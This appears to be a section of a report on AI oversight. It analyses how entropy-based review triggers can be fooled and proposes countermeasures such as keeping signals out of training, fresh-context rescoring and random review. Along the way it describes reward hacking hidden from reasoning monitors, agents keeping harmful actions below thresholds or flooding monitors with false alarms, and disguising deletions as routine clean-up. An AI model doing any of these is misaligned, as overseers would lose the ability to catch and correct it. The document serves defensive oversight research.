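The lack of studies showing faked entropy is weak evidence that models can't do it, because few researchers have looked. As a precedent, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

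### Training that changes a signal without intent

Training can make a signal misleading even if the model has no access to its confidence and no reason to hide it. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

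Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

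If there were 100 hacks at the start and their number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, then by a rough estimate from these figures the silent ones would have increased from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have missed this increase and recorded a large improvement.

The same could happen to an uncertainty signal if developers penalised a model for setting off the trigger. But the comparison doesn't hold for token entropy, because a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut, while it can't lower the entropy of a command without changing how often it chooses that command.

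Suppose training penalises entropy whenever the server agent names a command. For one folder, the agent gives "archive" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4. The easiest way to reduce the entropy is to favour the likelier option, so the agent learns to archive this folder every time. For another folder, "delete" has 0.6, so the same penalty teaches the agent to delete it every time instead of 60% of the time. The trigger no longer fires for either folder because the penalty has removed the agent's indecision rather than hidden it, but the agent's decision about the second folder has become worse.

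Reinforcement learning can similarly reduce entropy even when training doesn't penalize it. Research from 2024 also showed that outsiders who can train a model can change how uncertain it appears.

Overconfidence is common anyway. Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale GPT-4o's token probabilities with a temperature of 4.1 to match its accuracy. With two options, that lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.75. An overseer who relied on the original figure would have greatly underestimated the risk of error, though nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to mislead anyone.

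Mason and Anand prove a result that helps explain how training can reward false confidence. If checking a claim takes more resources than a reviewer has, the reviewer must reward it the same whether it is true or invented. Training then can't teach the model to make the claim only when it is true. They add that reviewers usually prefer a plausible answer to a refusal, which favours confident invention. The proof covers only claims the reviewer can't check, so it isn't an argument against training on claims that are easy to check.

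### Too many alarms

An agent that appears unsure everywhere can defeat a trigger as effectively as one that always appears confident. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the trigger flagged 535, of which 40 were harmful. Suppose the agent's wording becomes so varied that the trigger fires on half of the 9,900 harmless actions and still on 40 of the 100 harmful ones, for a total of 4,990 flags. If the overseer can still review only 535 actions and picks them at random from the flags, about four will be harmful. Picking 535 at random from all 10,000 actions would catch about five, so using the trigger is now slightly worse than not having one.

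The overseer could instead rank the actions by entropy and review the top 535. This works if the agent's entropy has risen by the same amount on every action, because the ranking doesn't change, but it fails if entropy has risen only on harmless actions.

False alarms are easy to notice. If the share of flagged actions jumps from 5% to 50%, that is a good reason to pause the agent and find out why. The jump doesn't prove manipulation, since an ordinary model update can also multiply false alarms, as Shire and Kim found with their probes. Uncertainty that is wrongly low gives no such warning, because the trigger also doesn't fire when the agent is working well.

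### Keeping the signal out of training

The simplest protection is never to reward or penalise a model for the signal its overseer uses. Mason and Anand propose a more general rule, that a model should not be able to improve the checking signal by doing better at its main task. Existing training methods that penalise high or low entropy already break the first rule.

Pressure can also be indirect. If a developer trains five versions of an agent and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, the signal has influenced the result even though it was never part of the reward. The same is true if the agent earns less reward for taking longer and every alarm causes a delay. A developer could avoid some of this by training on one signal, such as stated confidence, and keeping another, such as a probe, only for oversight, but the two are partly related, so changes to one may still affect the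 other.

### Scoring the output again

Another protection is to have the software score the agent's output again in a fresh context, without the conversation or reasoning that led to it. Kumaran and colleagues collected verbal ratings in a separate run of this kind, and the ratings added information that the token probabilities didn't contain. A fresh context helps most when the agent's aim came from something in the original conversation, such as the emails in the blackmail tests. If training produced the aim, the same model will still have it in the new context. The model may also recognise its own work, an ability found in earlier studies that Baldelli and colleagues cite.

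Using a different model avoids some of these problems. Mason and Anand conclude that the entropy of their four small models depended mostly on the questions, so an acting model with much lower entropy than other models at the same step would stand out. But entropy agreed much less across their larger models, so many of these differences would have harmless causes. A backdoored model might also stand out, since other models would not share its training.

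The second model has to examine the original evidence. Mason and Anand prove that adding more judges doesn't help if each one reads only what the previous judge passed on, because no judge can recover information that an earlier one left out. In the server example, the second model should see the folder's contents, the backup log and the exact command, because if it sees only the agent's explanation, it will judge how believable that explanation is.

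### Reviewing some actions at random

Random review works whatever the agent's uncertainty looks like. If an overseer reviews each action with probability r, and an agent takes k bad actions, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Bad actions (k) | 1% of actions reviewed | 5% of actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

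The agent must not be able to predict which actions the overseer will review, so the software should choose them at random, outside the systems that the agent can read. It should also sample individual actions rather than whole runs. If all 100 bad actions happen in one run and the overseer reviews 1% of runs, the chance of finding any of them is 1%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only a share d of them, r becomes r × d. If d equals the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing 1% of actions gives a 13% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions, instead of 63%.

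Random reviews leave less time for reviewing flagged actions. Suppose the overseer with 535 reviews spends 100 of them on random actions. If the trigger works as before, the overseer will find about 33 harmful actions among the flagged ones instead of 40. But if the agent has learned to keep all its harmful actions below the threshold, the overseer will find none by reviewing only flagged actions, while the random reviews give a 63% chance of finding at least one. The overseer would also learn from finding even one that the trigger is missing harmful actions.

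An agent that misbehaves very rarely is much harder to catch this way. If one in every thousand of its actions is harmful, a 1% review of 10,000 actions has only a 10% chance of finding any of the ten harmful ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single action that destroys the only copy of some records, the overseer would have to review 95% of all actions. It makes more sense to review every irreversible action, however certain the agent appears. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, that would mean about 80 reviews per 10,000 actions. Something other than the acting model would have to decide which actions are irreversible, because otherwise the agent could avoid review by describing a deletion as a routine clean-up.
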